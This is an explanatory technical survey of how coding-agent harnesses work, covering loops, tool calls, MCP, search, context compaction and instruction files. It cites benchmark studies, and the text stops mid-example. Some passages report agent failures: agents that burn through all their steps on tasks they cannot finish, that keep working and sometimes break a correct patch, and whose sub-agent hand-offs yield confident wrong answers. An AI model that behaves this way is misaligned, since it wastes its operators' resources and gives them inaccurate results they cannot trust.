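Next-edit suggestions resemble an agent loop when a programmer presses Tab through a file, because each accepted edit, such as a new argument in `db.py`, becomes part of the next prompt. But only the edit returns to the model. No command runs, so the model gets no test results showing whether the edit broke something, and nothing more happens until the programmer acts. Cursor also trains on accepted and rejected suggestions, but that feedback changes later versions of the model and doesn't help with the current task.

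A one-shot multi-file edit isn't agentic either, because if the tests fail afterwards, the programmer has to notice and ask again. Aider is harder to classify because its model can't call tools, but Aider itself can run a linter and the tests after the model's edits, send any errors back to the model, and repeat this up to a set number of times. This agentic repair loop could fix the failing import in the example without help, but it couldn't search the repository for a forgotten caller.

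A programmer who pastes each error into a chat window by hand may give the model almost the same text as in the trace above and get the same fix. The chat tool still isn't agentic, because the programmer is doing the harness's job, even though the model's part might be identical. The practical difference is large, since someone might copy and paste through eight rounds but probably wouldn't through 48.

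### How loops end and fail

Ending OpenDev's loop at the right time is difficult. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, calls a special tool to declare the task complete, uses up its attempts to recover from errors, or reaches the step limit.

Some runs end too early. If the model stops right after a tool has failed, OpenDev adds a hint about the error and continues, up to three times. It also checks the agent's to-do list for unfinished items before accepting that the work is complete.

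The most obvious early ending is an empty run, in which the agent changes nothing. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) counts these for SWE-agent, where they usually followed repeated invalid edits, output that the harness couldn't parse, or a cycle of the same tool calls. Replacing SWE-agent's text-based editing with structured commands cut empty runs from 233 to 36 for GPT-5-nano and from 35 to 6 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-nano's success rate also rose by 20.8 percentage points, so in many of its empty runs the model had been able to make the change but failed to express it. The small model Qwen3-8B also had fewer empty runs, 138 instead of 179, but solved no more tasks.

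Repeated calls, which Yao and colleagues saw in 2022, are still common enough that harnesses check for them. OpenDev compares the tool name and arguments of each call with those of the last 20. At the third identical call, it skips the action and warns the model. If the model tries again, OpenDev asks the user whether to continue. This rule can also flag useful repetition: an agent that runs the test suite after every edit makes the same call each time, so the third run would trigger the warning even though the code had changed. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* avoids some of these false alarms by flagging ordinary repeats only when the same call gives the same result at least four times. It has separate rules for an action that fails three times and for two actions that keep alternating.

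Agents also continue when they can't succeed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added obstacles, such as a read-only source folder, to solvable repair tasks. They gave eight models 80 steps per task, which was enough for 98.5% of the runs without a lasting obstacle. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence to establish this, but 34.0% used up all their steps anyway. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, reduced that to 6.7%, but a few runs gave up on tasks they could have finished.

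A higher step limit wouldn't fix most failed runs, because they go wrong early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) locates the decisive step in 47 runs, and the median position of that step is 28% of the way through the run. In seven of these runs, no explicit sign of failure appeared after the first edit, and the agent usually submitted a patch that didn't work.

Agents that solve a task tend to keep working after the code is correct. Cim and colleagues measured this by saving the code after every step and running the benchmark's hidden tests on it afterwards, so the agents never saw the results. In successful runs, the median share of steps taken after the code was already correct was 35% to 60% for the two open models they studied most, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna. Across the models with a breakdown of these extra steps, about half to two-thirds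 went to running tests and other checks. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and finished with a wrong one.

Some of that extra work is useful. In the running example, the five calls after call 3 repaired a test file that the programmer would otherwise have found broken. If the example were a SWE-bench task, those calls, 62.5% of the run, would count as delay, because the hidden tests would include a new version of `tests/test_db.py` and the code would count as correct after call 3.

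An agent also can't know whether its first edit is correct. Among the SWE-bench Verified runs in which Qwen3-Coder reached a correct patch at any point, its first edit was already correct in 82%. Stopping there would have lost the other 18%, while continuing lost 1%. On the harder tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the first edit by the model Seed-OSS was correct in only 38% of such runs, and continuing lost 4%.

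## How does a language model call a tool?

A model calls a tool by writing a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments.

### One call from start to finish

In the `get_user` example, the agent has to read `db.py` before it can change the function. It can ask for the file because the prompt already contains a schema for each tool, which is a machine-readable description of what the tool does and what arguments it takes. Nikolic published the schema for the file-reading tool in Copilot's agent mode. In simplified form, with shorter descriptions, it looks like this:

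```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "description": "Read a range of lines from a file.",
  "parameters": {
    "filePath": "string: absolute path",
    "startLineNumberBaseZero": "number: first line, counting from 0",
    "endLineNumberBaseZero": "number: last line, included"
  },
  "required": ["filePath", "startLineNumberBaseZero", "endLineNumberBaseZero"]
}
```

According to the description in the full schema, the tool also returns an outline of the rest of a long file, and the model may call it again if the first call didn't return enough. Even the parameter names contain instructions. Code editors usually number lines from 1, so without `BaseZero` in the name a model could easily ask for the wrong lines. Nikolic wrote that refining these descriptions and the main prompt took up much of the development time.

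To read the first 40 lines of `db.py`, the model writes:

```json
{
  "name": "read_file",
  "arguments": {
    "filePath": "/project/db.py",
    "startLineNumberBaseZero": 0,
    "endLineNumberBaseZero": 39
  }
}
```

This is still only text, so the harness has to recognise it as a call. Many harnesses leave this to the model provider's API, the interface that software uses to send requests to the model. The API accepts the schemas in a separate field and returns calls separately from ordinary text. Other harnesses search the model's reply for calls in an agreed format. AutoCodeRover, one of the 13 harnesses that Rombaut compared, lets the model name the tools it wants in ordinary language. A second model call then converts the reply into structured text, with up to five retries.

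The harness checks the call before running it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness with three checks for any action that touches the project. It rejects paths outside the project folder, blocks edits to any file that the model hasn't read in the current session, and classifies each action as allowed, forbidden or in need of approval.

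The tool's result goes back to the model as text, even if the call fails. If the model tries to read `/project/src/db.py` and no such file exists, it receives an error message and can search for the right path. Fan and colleagues' harness truncates any result longer than 24,000 characters.

Some faulty calls look correct. A model's replies have a length limit, and a reply that reaches it may stop in the middle of a call. If the model was writing a new version of `api.py`, the harness might save half a file. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of 11 harnesses and found that one, Pi, guards against this by running none of the calls in a reply that reaches the limit.

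### Several calls in one reply

When one reply contains several calls, as in the running example, the harness has to decide which ones it can safely run at the same time. If it runs tests during an edit, for instance, they might check the old code.

The harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied differ in which tool calls they run at the same time. Claude Code treats a tool as unsafe to run alongside others unless its developers have marked it as safe, so searches and file reads run together while edits and shell commands run alone. Pi runs calls together by default but queues edits to the same file. Gemini CLI always makes edits one at a time, and it adds an option to every tool's schema that lets the model make a call wait for the previous one.

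### How models learn to write calls

Models learn to write calls in training. *Toolformer*, an early experiment, showed that a language model can learn to use outside tools. *Gorilla* showed that a model can write accurate calls when given the functions' documentation. Developers now usually train a model on example transcripts in which the correct call follows some schemas and a request. They often then use reinforcement learning on whole tasks, where the reward can depend on whether the tests pass.

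Training can also make a model better at using some tools than others. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a harness that gives OpenAI's models one editing tool and gives Anthropic's models and Alibaba's Qwen models another, because each group works better with its own. The harness also gives a tool for recording thoughts to older Qwen models that cannot reason between calls. A model may even call a tool it learned in training that the harness doesn't offer, as Fan and colleagues observed in their smallest model.

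### What MCP adds

A harness comes with a fixed set of tools, but a programmer may also want the agent to use a company's issue tracker or database. Without a common standard, someone would have to write a separate connection for every pair of assistant and service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard for these connections.

A developer writes a program, called an MCP server, that offers a service's functions as tools. The server sends the harness a list of these tools with their schemas, and the harness adds them to its own list. The model calls them like any other tool, and the harness passes each call to the server and returns the result to the model. In the running example, a server connected to the database's logs could let the agent check whether user lookups ever take longer than five seconds.

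By July 2026, eight of the 11 harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' study supported MCP, including the four made by model developers (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe). The exceptions were Aider, Pi and mini-SWE-agent. When Nikolic introduced Copilot's agent mode in February 2025, MCP was still an idea to explore, but Copilot supported it by the time agent mode left preview.

Every MCP tool's schema takes up space in the prompt, whether or not the model uses the tool. Claude Code therefore loads some schemas only when the model needs them. Codex CLI gives the model a tool for finding other tools, and it rebuilds its tool list before every model call to pick up changes in the connected servers. Outside servers also bring security risks, which a later section covers.

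### How many tools agents have

In Rombaut's comparison, the number of tools a model could call ranged from 0 in Aider to 37 in Moatless Tools, though Moatless Tools typically offers about 15 in one session. Cline has at least 27. Mini-SWE-agent has only one tool, the shell, which runs any command a programmer could type in a terminal.

The number of tools in a harness mostly reflects how finely its developers divide the same work. Rombaut found four abilities in every harness that lets the model choose its own actions: reading files, searching the project, editing files and executing commands. Moatless Tools has six tools for searching alone, including one for finding classes and another for finding functions, while Mini-SWE-agent does all four kinds of work with shell commands. Moatless Tools was the only harness with a dedicated tool for testing or linting; the others run tests as ordinary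 commands.

Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in Claude Code, based on a copy of its source code that circulated in March 2026, and 69 in Hermes, an open-source harness that also works as a general assistant. A model may use only a few of the tools available to it. The harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* has 15 tools, but a model typically uses two, a shell and an editor.

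### SWE-agent and interfaces designed for models

In early 2024, models did poorly with only a shell. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found that the shell lacked a simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file and gave no warning when an edit broke the code. They argued that models need software designed for them, just as programmers benefit from code editors, and called such software an agent-computer interface.

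SWE-agent added a small set of commands to the shell. Its search command listed up to 50 matches. If there were more, it listed none and prompted the model to narrow the query. A file viewer displayed 100 lines at a time. A single edit command replaced a range of lines and displayed the new version. A linter checked each edit, and SWE-agent discarded any that introduced serious errors and showed the model what was wrong.

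With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The same model with only a shell solved 11.0% if its prompt included a worked example and 7.3% if it didn't. Yang and colleagues' headline gain of 10.7 percentage points is over the 7.3% result, and the gain over the 11.0% result is 7 points. On the full SWE-bench, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of tasks, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system, which did not use feedback.

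Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Success rate on SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |

Each percentage point is only three tasks, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Surprisingly, showing matches one at a time, as many code editors do for people, was worse than having no search commands. The model tended to look through every match, which used up its budget or context window. The linter mattered because one bad edit often led to more. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failed edit.

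Models have since become much better with a plain shell. SWE-agent's developers later released mini-SWE-agent, which has no special commands. *SWE-ABS* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, using only a shell, as solving 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in November 2025. With the stricter tests that *SWE-ABS* added, the figure was 58.0%. SWE-bench Verified leaves out many unfair tasks, so these results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, but the difference is too large for the change in tasks to explain fully.

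A shell-only harness is now a common way to compare models. *ProgramBench* (2026) used mini-SWE-agent because it has no specially written tools or prompts that could favour one model over another. *CrossSWE* (2026) used the same harness to test newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Six tool designs with the same abilities

SWE-agent changed several things at once, so its results don't show whether its tools let the model do more or just made the same actions easier. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, separated these effects by comparing six designs with nearly the same abilities. They tested each design with three models on 65 issues from SWE-bench Live, a benchmark built to avoid tasks that models may have seen in training. Each combination of design and model attempted every issue ten times, for a total of 11,700 runs.

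One design had only a shell. Four others added something to it:

- simple tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files
- a search that accepts questions in ordinary language and passes them to a sub-agent, which looks for the code with shell commands
- a list for recording hypotheses about the bug
- a scratchpad for notes.

In the sixth design, the model wrote Python code instead of calling separate tools. Xu and colleagues inspected 100 of these Python actions, and 97 did something the shell-only agent could also do.

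For each model, the success rate was similar in all six designs. Consistency was not. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds five times out of five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This measure is called pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If *c* of *n* attempts at a task succeeded, then for that task

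pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C counts combinations, as in the formula for pass@k. More attempts raise pass@k, which needs only one success, but lower pass^k, which needs all of them to succeed.

Two agents with the same success rate can have very different pass^k scores. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has a pass^5 of 50%. An agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt has a pass^5 of about 3%. A programmer would probably prefer the first, since it is easier to learn which tasks it can solve.

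The table shows pass^5 for each design:

| Design | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 4.6% | 29.0% | 29.6% |
| Shell and simple tools | 10.6% | 30.4% | 31.3% |
| Shell and ordinary-language search | 5.1% | 25.8% | 31.4% |
| Shell and hypothesis list | 4.0% | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| Shell and scratchpad | 2.9% | 26.8% | 27.9% |
| Python only | 1.6% | 26.5% | 28.3% |

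Only the simple tools helped all three models. The gain was large for Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest model, whose pass^9 rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. For the other two, the gain in pass^5 was about one task out of 65. The gain persisted for Kimi K2.5 when Xu and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 10 to 30, but they didn't repeat this check with Claude.

Fewer mistakes in using the tools may explain the gain in consistency, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this directly. With only a shell, Qwen3-Coder-30B made 3.11 such errors per run, compared with 0.35 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.54 for Claude. Simple tools cut Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Errors such as wrong file paths rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the tools reported mistakes that the shell had let pass.

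The search tool changed which files the models read. Xu and colleagues counted a file as relevant if at least three successful runs in every design had read it. With ordinary-language search, Claude read 64.3% of the relevant files, up from 57.8%, but the share of its reading that was relevant fell from 91.9% to 81.6%. The other two models followed the same pattern. Reading more widely made little difference to the final patches, which stayed similar from one attempt to the next.

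Python was the cheapest design. It needed 40% fewer steps than the shell for Qwen3-Coder-30B, 28% for Kimi K2.5 and 31% for Claude. A model can write a short program that finds every call to `get_user`, changes them and runs the tests in one step. Because the harness resends the whole history at each step, fewer steps mean far fewer input tokens. However, Python made all three models slightly less consistent on pass^5.

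Simple tools reduced input tokens by 32% for the weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B but increased them by 20% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude. The stronger models often combined several operations in one shell command, so they needed more steps with separate tools.

The hypothesis list and scratchpad had little effect. The models mostly used the scratchpad to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway, and they rarely recorded more than one hypothesis. More elaborate versions of these tools might do better.

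### When a shell is enough

Fan and colleagues studied a similar question as part of a larger experiment. They kept the agent loop fixed and varied three parts of the harness: planning, tools and the handling of the context window. The four models were three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion). The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks.

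The experiments covered 22 settings for each of eight pairs of model and benchmark, or 176 in total. Twenty of the settings combined a context-handling method with a window size, one left out planning, and one provided only a shell. Later sections cover the results for planning and context.

The standard version had a shell and seven other tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and fetching web pages. The shell-only version lacked those seven. Both used planning and a context window of 128,000 tokens. Costs are averages per task.

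| Model | Benchmark | Success with all tools | Success with shell only | Cost with all tools | Cost with shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | SWE-bench Verified | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 30B | Terminal-Bench | 13.5% | 3.4% | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | SWE-bench Verified | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | Terminal-Bench | 28.1% | 23.6% | $0.28 | $0.41 |
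| Nemotron-3 550B | SWE-bench Verified | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | Terminal-Bench | 44.9% | 50.6% | $2.43 | $1.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 | $1.72 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Terminal-Bench | 37.1% | 43.8% | $2.22 | $2.75 |

The smallest model needed the extra tools. Without them, it kept calling tools it had learned in training, which the harness could not run. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls, and the average run fell from 71 turns to 15. The shell-only version therefore cost less mostly because its runs ended early.

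The largest Nemotron model solved more tasks with only a shell, and its costs fell by 53% on SWE-bench Verified and 30% on Terminal-Bench. It wrote longer commands that did more at once. On SWE-bench Verified it made 32% fewer calls, and its typical largest edit grew from 18 lines to 54. The gain in success was statistically significant on SWE-bench Verified, but on Terminal-Bench it was only five tasks out of 89 and could be due to chance. Fan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so they could not test Xu and colleagues' finding that extra tools make a strong model more consistent.

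Mistral's results don't fit a simple division between weak and strong models. With all the tools, it did slightly better than the largest Nemotron model on SWE-bench Verified, but with only a shell it solved 116 fewer tasks. With only a shell, 32.8% of its runs ended without an edit to any file, compared with 1.2% with all the tools. Among its failed runs, the share that never found the right file rose from 16.0% to 41.4%. On Terminal-Bench, it solved six more tasks with only a shell, but the difference was not statistically significant and it cost more.

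Fan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of work in each benchmark. With every tool available, Mistral used the shell for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40.4% on SWE-bench Verified, where it relied more on the dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing. Removing those tools therefore took away a much larger share of what it normally used on SWE-bench Verified than on Terminal-Bench.

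The shell-only version also had different instructions and no automatic check for errors after each edit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tools. But the missing check can't explain the runs in which Mistral never made an edit.

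## How does an agent find the right code and keep it in view?

An agent has to find the few files that matter for a task, often among thousands, and everything it reads while searching takes up space in its context window.

### Searching on demand or preparing an index

In eight of the 13 harnesses that Rombaut compared, including Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, the model does the searching. It calls a tool such as grep, which lists every line containing a given piece of text, then opens the files that look relevant and searches again. The other five harnesses do some of the narrowing down or analysis of the code for the model.

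Grep suits the running example well. One search of all the folders for `get_user` finds every place that needs changing. Grep reads the current files, so there is no index to go out of date. But it finds only matching text. If the request were to "limit how long a user lookup can take", the model would have to guess which names the programmers had used, and a search for `lookup` might find nothing. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) points out that grep also doesn't directly show which function calls which or which class inherits from which, so an agent has to work these links out through a series of searches.

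An embedding index helps when the request and the code use different words. The harness splits the files into chunks, and a separate model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers. Its training gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. The harness converts the agent's query *q* in the same way and returns the chunks *c* with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

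Microsoft (2025) gave an example of semantic search from Copilot in Visual Studio, where it matched "deleting not synchronous modifiers" with "removing Async modifiers". Keyword search also returned a test file that had little to do with the question.

Cursor starts building its index when the programmer opens a project. According to Stribling's *Securely indexing large codebases*, a simple approach can take hours on a repository with tens of thousands of files, and semantic search isn't available until at least 80% of the indexing is finished. Another problem is that a chunk boundary can cut a function in half.

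A syntax-tree index records the structure of source code, which grep ignores. A parser breaks the code into classes, functions and calls, so a search for the method `process` returns its definition instead of every line containing the word. AutoCodeRover and Moatless Tools offer searches of this kind. Prometheus stores the trees in a graph database, where the model can follow the links between pieces of code.

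### Aider's repository map

Aider's model has no search tools, so Aider sends it a map of the repository with each request. Aider's *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) explains the method, which has four steps:

1. Aider parses every source file with tree-sitter, a parser that many code editors use, and records where the code defines each name and where it uses it. In the example, `db.py` defines `get_user`, and the other three files use it.
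2. It builds a graph in which each file is a node. A link runs from a file that uses a name to the file that defines it, so `api.py`, `jobs.py` and `tests/test_db.py` all link to `db.py`.
3. It ranks the files with PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed for web pages. A file scores highly if many other files link to it, especially files with high scores of their own.
4. It adds definitions to the map in order of rank, using a binary search to find the largest number that fits the token budget. The default budget in 2023 was 1,000 tokens, or roughly 100 lines.

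In its usual form, PageRank gives file *f* the score

*r*(*f*) = (1 − *d*) · *p*(*f*) + *d* · Σ *r*(*g*) · *w*(*g*, *f*) / *W*(*g*)

The sum covers every file *g* that links to *f*, where *w*(*g*, *f*) is the weight of that link and *W*(*g*) is the total weight of all links from *g*. Each file has a starting share *p*(*f*), and *d* is usually 0.85. If the four files in the example start with equal shares, and `db.py`, which links to nothing, spreads its score evenly across all four, `db.py` ends up with 0.54 and the others with 0.15 each.

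Aider adjusts the ranking to fit the conversation. Rombaut found that it gives names mentioned in the conversation ten times the normal weight and files that the user has added to the chat fifty times. As docs.rs' *repo-mapper 0.0.1*, a port of the algorithm, explains, the files that rank highest are those that define names used by the files in the chat. If the user adds `api.py`, the map is likely to include this:

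```text
db.py:
⋮...
│def get_user(id):
⋮...
```

The model can now write a correct call to `get_user` without the rest of `db.py`. But the map lists only definitions, so it doesn't show that `jobs.py` calls the function. For the rename, the user still has to know which files to add. Aider described finding all the code that needs changing as future work.

### Does semantic search beat grep?

Cursor's agent has both grep and semantic search. *Improving agent with semantic search*, by Cursor researchers Heule, Jia and Jain, compares it with a version that had no semantic search. On the company's own set of questions about codebases, semantic search raised accuracy by an average of 12.5% (6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model). The effect on live users was much smaller, partly because many requests need no search. Programmers kept 0.3% more of the agent's code with semantic search, or 2.6% more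 in projects with at least 1,000 files. Cursor also trains its own embedding model on records of what its agent searched for and eventually needed, so other companies may not get the same results with an ordinary one.

SuperAGI, which makes the coding agent SuperCoder, also tested its own index. The index combines embeddings, keyword search and a graph of function calls. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 three times on 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python. SuperCoder solved 50.4% of the tasks with the index and 41.9% without it. In 84.5% of runs with the index, the first five files the agent turned to included at least one that the developers had changed, compared with 44.3% without it.

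They also ran OpenCode, another company's harness, which relies on grep and file reads. It solved 45.3% of the tasks and found a right file among the first five in 75.3% of runs. Neither result differed significantly from SuperCoder's with the index. The index may therefore help SuperCoder partly because SuperCoder searches poorly without it.

Researchers at Yildiz Technical University and the company Intellica found a larger gap in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026). They asked four models 720 questions about 15 Python repositories. Agents with semantic search answered 65.2% correctly, compared with 46.2% for agents that explored the files with commands such as grep. But the second group also had planning tools and handed the exploration to a sub-agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the search method. Much of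 the gap comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which did 49.6 percentage points better with semantic search, while the other three models gained 5.6 to 10.6. The advantage of semantic search was smaller in larger repositories, the opposite of what Cursor found.

*Embeddings vs. Grep* helps to explain why results differ so much. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group tested search without an agent on 1,265 descriptions of changes to ten Python repositories. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how high it ranked the files that developers had edited within its first ten results. On issues from SWE-bench Verified, embeddings led keyword search by 0.121. However, both methods searched files split into chunks, which suits embeddings but handicaps keyword search. When keyword search could use whole files, the lead fell to 0.034 on these issues, but it was still 0.059 to 0.125 on the text of ordinary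 pull requests.

Xue and colleagues then had a language model add likely function names and error messages to each query. Keyword search now scored higher than embeddings on all four sets of queries, though the difference was statistically significant on only one. A coding agent can do much the same by choosing its own search terms and trying others when they fail. Combining keyword search with embeddings worked better than either alone, which supports Cursor's decision to offer both.

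In a separate test on 96 tasks, Xue and colleagues gave an agent grep, a keyword index, an embedding index or a rule that chose between search methods. The share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about 4 percentage points. On a smaller set of tasks, that share ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the model and its setup. They didn't run the projects' tests, so these figures don't measure whether the edits were correct.

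Semantic search seems to matter more for small models, which are worse at guessing what to search for. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), small models found the right files more accurately with semantic search than with grep at every stage of training. After training, though, one of them did better with grep at finding the right classes and functions on SWE-bench Lite.

Two other results are less directly relevant. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) tested agents on filling in missing functions in research code. They passed 41.7% of the time with embeddings, 36.1% when they searched for themselves and 33.3% with syntax trees. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) found that grep beat semantic search in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, but the agents searched old chat conversations, not code.

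### Why history becomes expensive

Whatever the agent finds stays in the history, which the harness resends with every model call. If the first call has 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, fifty calls send 2.95 million input tokens. The last call contains the entire history in 108,000 tokens, so about 96% of the total had already been sent in earlier calls.

Prompt caching, which also speeds up completions by reusing stored results, makes this repetition cheaper because many providers charge less for cached tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and every repeated token came from the cache, the fifty calls would cost as much as 392,200 tokens at the normal price, a saving of 87%.

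A harness that deletes the oldest search result at every step loses much of this saving, because it changes the prompt near its start each time. SWE-agent has a setting that deletes old results in batches every few steps to avoid this.

Caching doesn't free space in the context window or help with "context rot", the tendency of models to become less accurate as irrelevant text builds up in the window. Even relevant code can make agents' results worse, as it did in *From Reproduction to Replication* when the window contained all of it.

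### Compaction

There are several ways to keep an agent's history short:

- **Dropping old tool output.** The harness replaces an old result, such as the contents of `db.py` from before the edit, with a short note. This costs nothing, but the model loses the details.
- **Storing it for recall.** The harness also saves the original outside the context window and gives the model a tool to fetch it.
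- **Summarising.** A model call turns older messages into a short account of the work so far. The summary can leave out something important, so Gemini CLI makes a second call to check for lost information.
- **Using sub-agents.** A sub-agent searches in its own context window and returns only its conclusions. The main agent might receive "`api.py` calls `get_user` twice and `jobs.py` calls it once" instead of pages of search results.

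Harnesses combine these methods in different ways. OpenCode first cuts old tool output but keeps the most recent 40,000 tokens, and summarises only afterwards. Cline lets the model decide when to compact, but can also compact automatically. Mini-SWE-agent has no compaction and crashes when its history no longer fits.

Fan and colleagues tested dropping, recall and summarising in the experiment described in the previous section. They gave their four models context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and compared four compaction methods with no compaction. Without compaction, a run ended as soon as its history outgrew the window. The table gives average success rates on SWE-bench Verified across the four models, with the gains calculated before rounding.

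| Context window | No compaction | With compaction (average of four methods) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 10.0% | 45.6% | 35.7 |
| 64,000 tokens | 34.3% | 50.2% | 15.9 |
| 96,000 tokens | 45.2% | 50.7% | 5.5 |
| 128,000 tokens | 48.1% | 50.8% | 2.7 |

Compaction mainly stopped runs from ending early. With the smallest window and no compaction, 78.7% of runs outgrew the window, and most runs ended while the agent was still looking for the right code. With the largest window, only 8.7% did. Agents with compaction did almost as well with 32,000 tokens as with 128,000, so they needed little of their history in full. Today's one-million-token windows would probably make compaction matter even less for tasks of this size, but longer tasks can still fill them.

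The four methods had similar success rates but different costs. The cheapest on average was a combination that dropped bulky tool output once the history reached 60% of the usable window and summarised the history only if it still reached 85%. Dropping output early often avoided the need for a summary, which takes an extra model call.

The models rarely used recall. With a 32,000-token window they fetched stored output about once every two tasks on average, and with 128,000 tokens less than once per 100 tasks. Adding recall to dropping didn't improve success overall. It helped in 15 comparisons, hurt in 14 and made no difference in three. The models could usually open a file or run a search again, which may explain why they rarely needed recall.

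Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found that 41.8% of the failures they examined in their grep-based agents occurred at the hand-off between the main agent and the sub-agent. Most of these ended in a confident wrong answer with no sign of an error. If a sub-agent's summary left out `jobs.py`, for example, the main agent would have no reason to look for it. Sub-agents kept the main window clean, but the grep-based agents still used more input tokens overall than the semantic-search agents with all four models.

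### Instruction files

Compaction keeps a session short, but it doesn't carry knowledge from one session to the next. Many projects therefore include an instruction file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness adds to the prompt at the start of every session. It typically describes the project's layout, the commands for building and testing it, and its coding conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories had one by early 2026. In some harnesses the model can add to these instructions. Gemini CLI, for instance, has a tool that appends notes to `GEMINI.md`.

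Evidence that instruction files such as AGENTS.md help agents is mixed. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written their own instruction files. Files generated by a language model lowered success by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, and raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised success by 2.4% and costs by up to 19%. None of the changes in success was statistically significant.

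The length of the files accounts for little of the extra cost. The average developer-written file had 641 words, which would add less than 2% to the tokens in the fifty-call example above. The agents followed the files' instructions, which led them to run more tests, read more files and, with the two GPT models, use more reasoning tokens. They also used the tools that the files named. For example, they ran uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Descriptions of the project's layout didn't help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps.

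*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three repositories, with three attempts at each task. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without instructions and 55.6% with them, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The experiment was small, and Khatri estimated that it would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time. In the attempts that came closest to passing, Khatri found mostly design or programming mistakes, which no description of the repository would have prevented.

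An instruction file can still save time. Khatri cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with `AGENTS.md` files finished sooner and wrote fewer tokens. In one case from Khatri's own experiment, the file for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran it an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file, and finished about 23% sooner with the file. That comparison covers only five tasks and wasn't statistically significant, and Codex showed no such saving.

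Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to instructions that agents need and can't find in the project's README. In the running example, a useful line would warn that no test covers `jobs.py`.

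## How does an agent change files?

Once an agent has found the code to change, the model has to describe the change in text that the harness can apply to the file. The notation for this description is called the edit format.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. *Diff* turns the old code *C* and the new code *C*′ into a description of the change, and *Patch* applies that description to the old code. The format works if, for any two pieces of code,

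Patch(*C*, Diff(*C*, *C*′)) = *C*′

In an agent, the model writes the description of the change, as *Diff* would, and the harness applies it, as *Patch* would. But the model isn't given the new code, *C*′, so it has to decide what that code should be while it writes the description.

### One change in five formats

Suppose `api.py` in the running example looks like this, with line numbers added on the left:

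```text
1  from db import get_user
2
3  def show_name(id):
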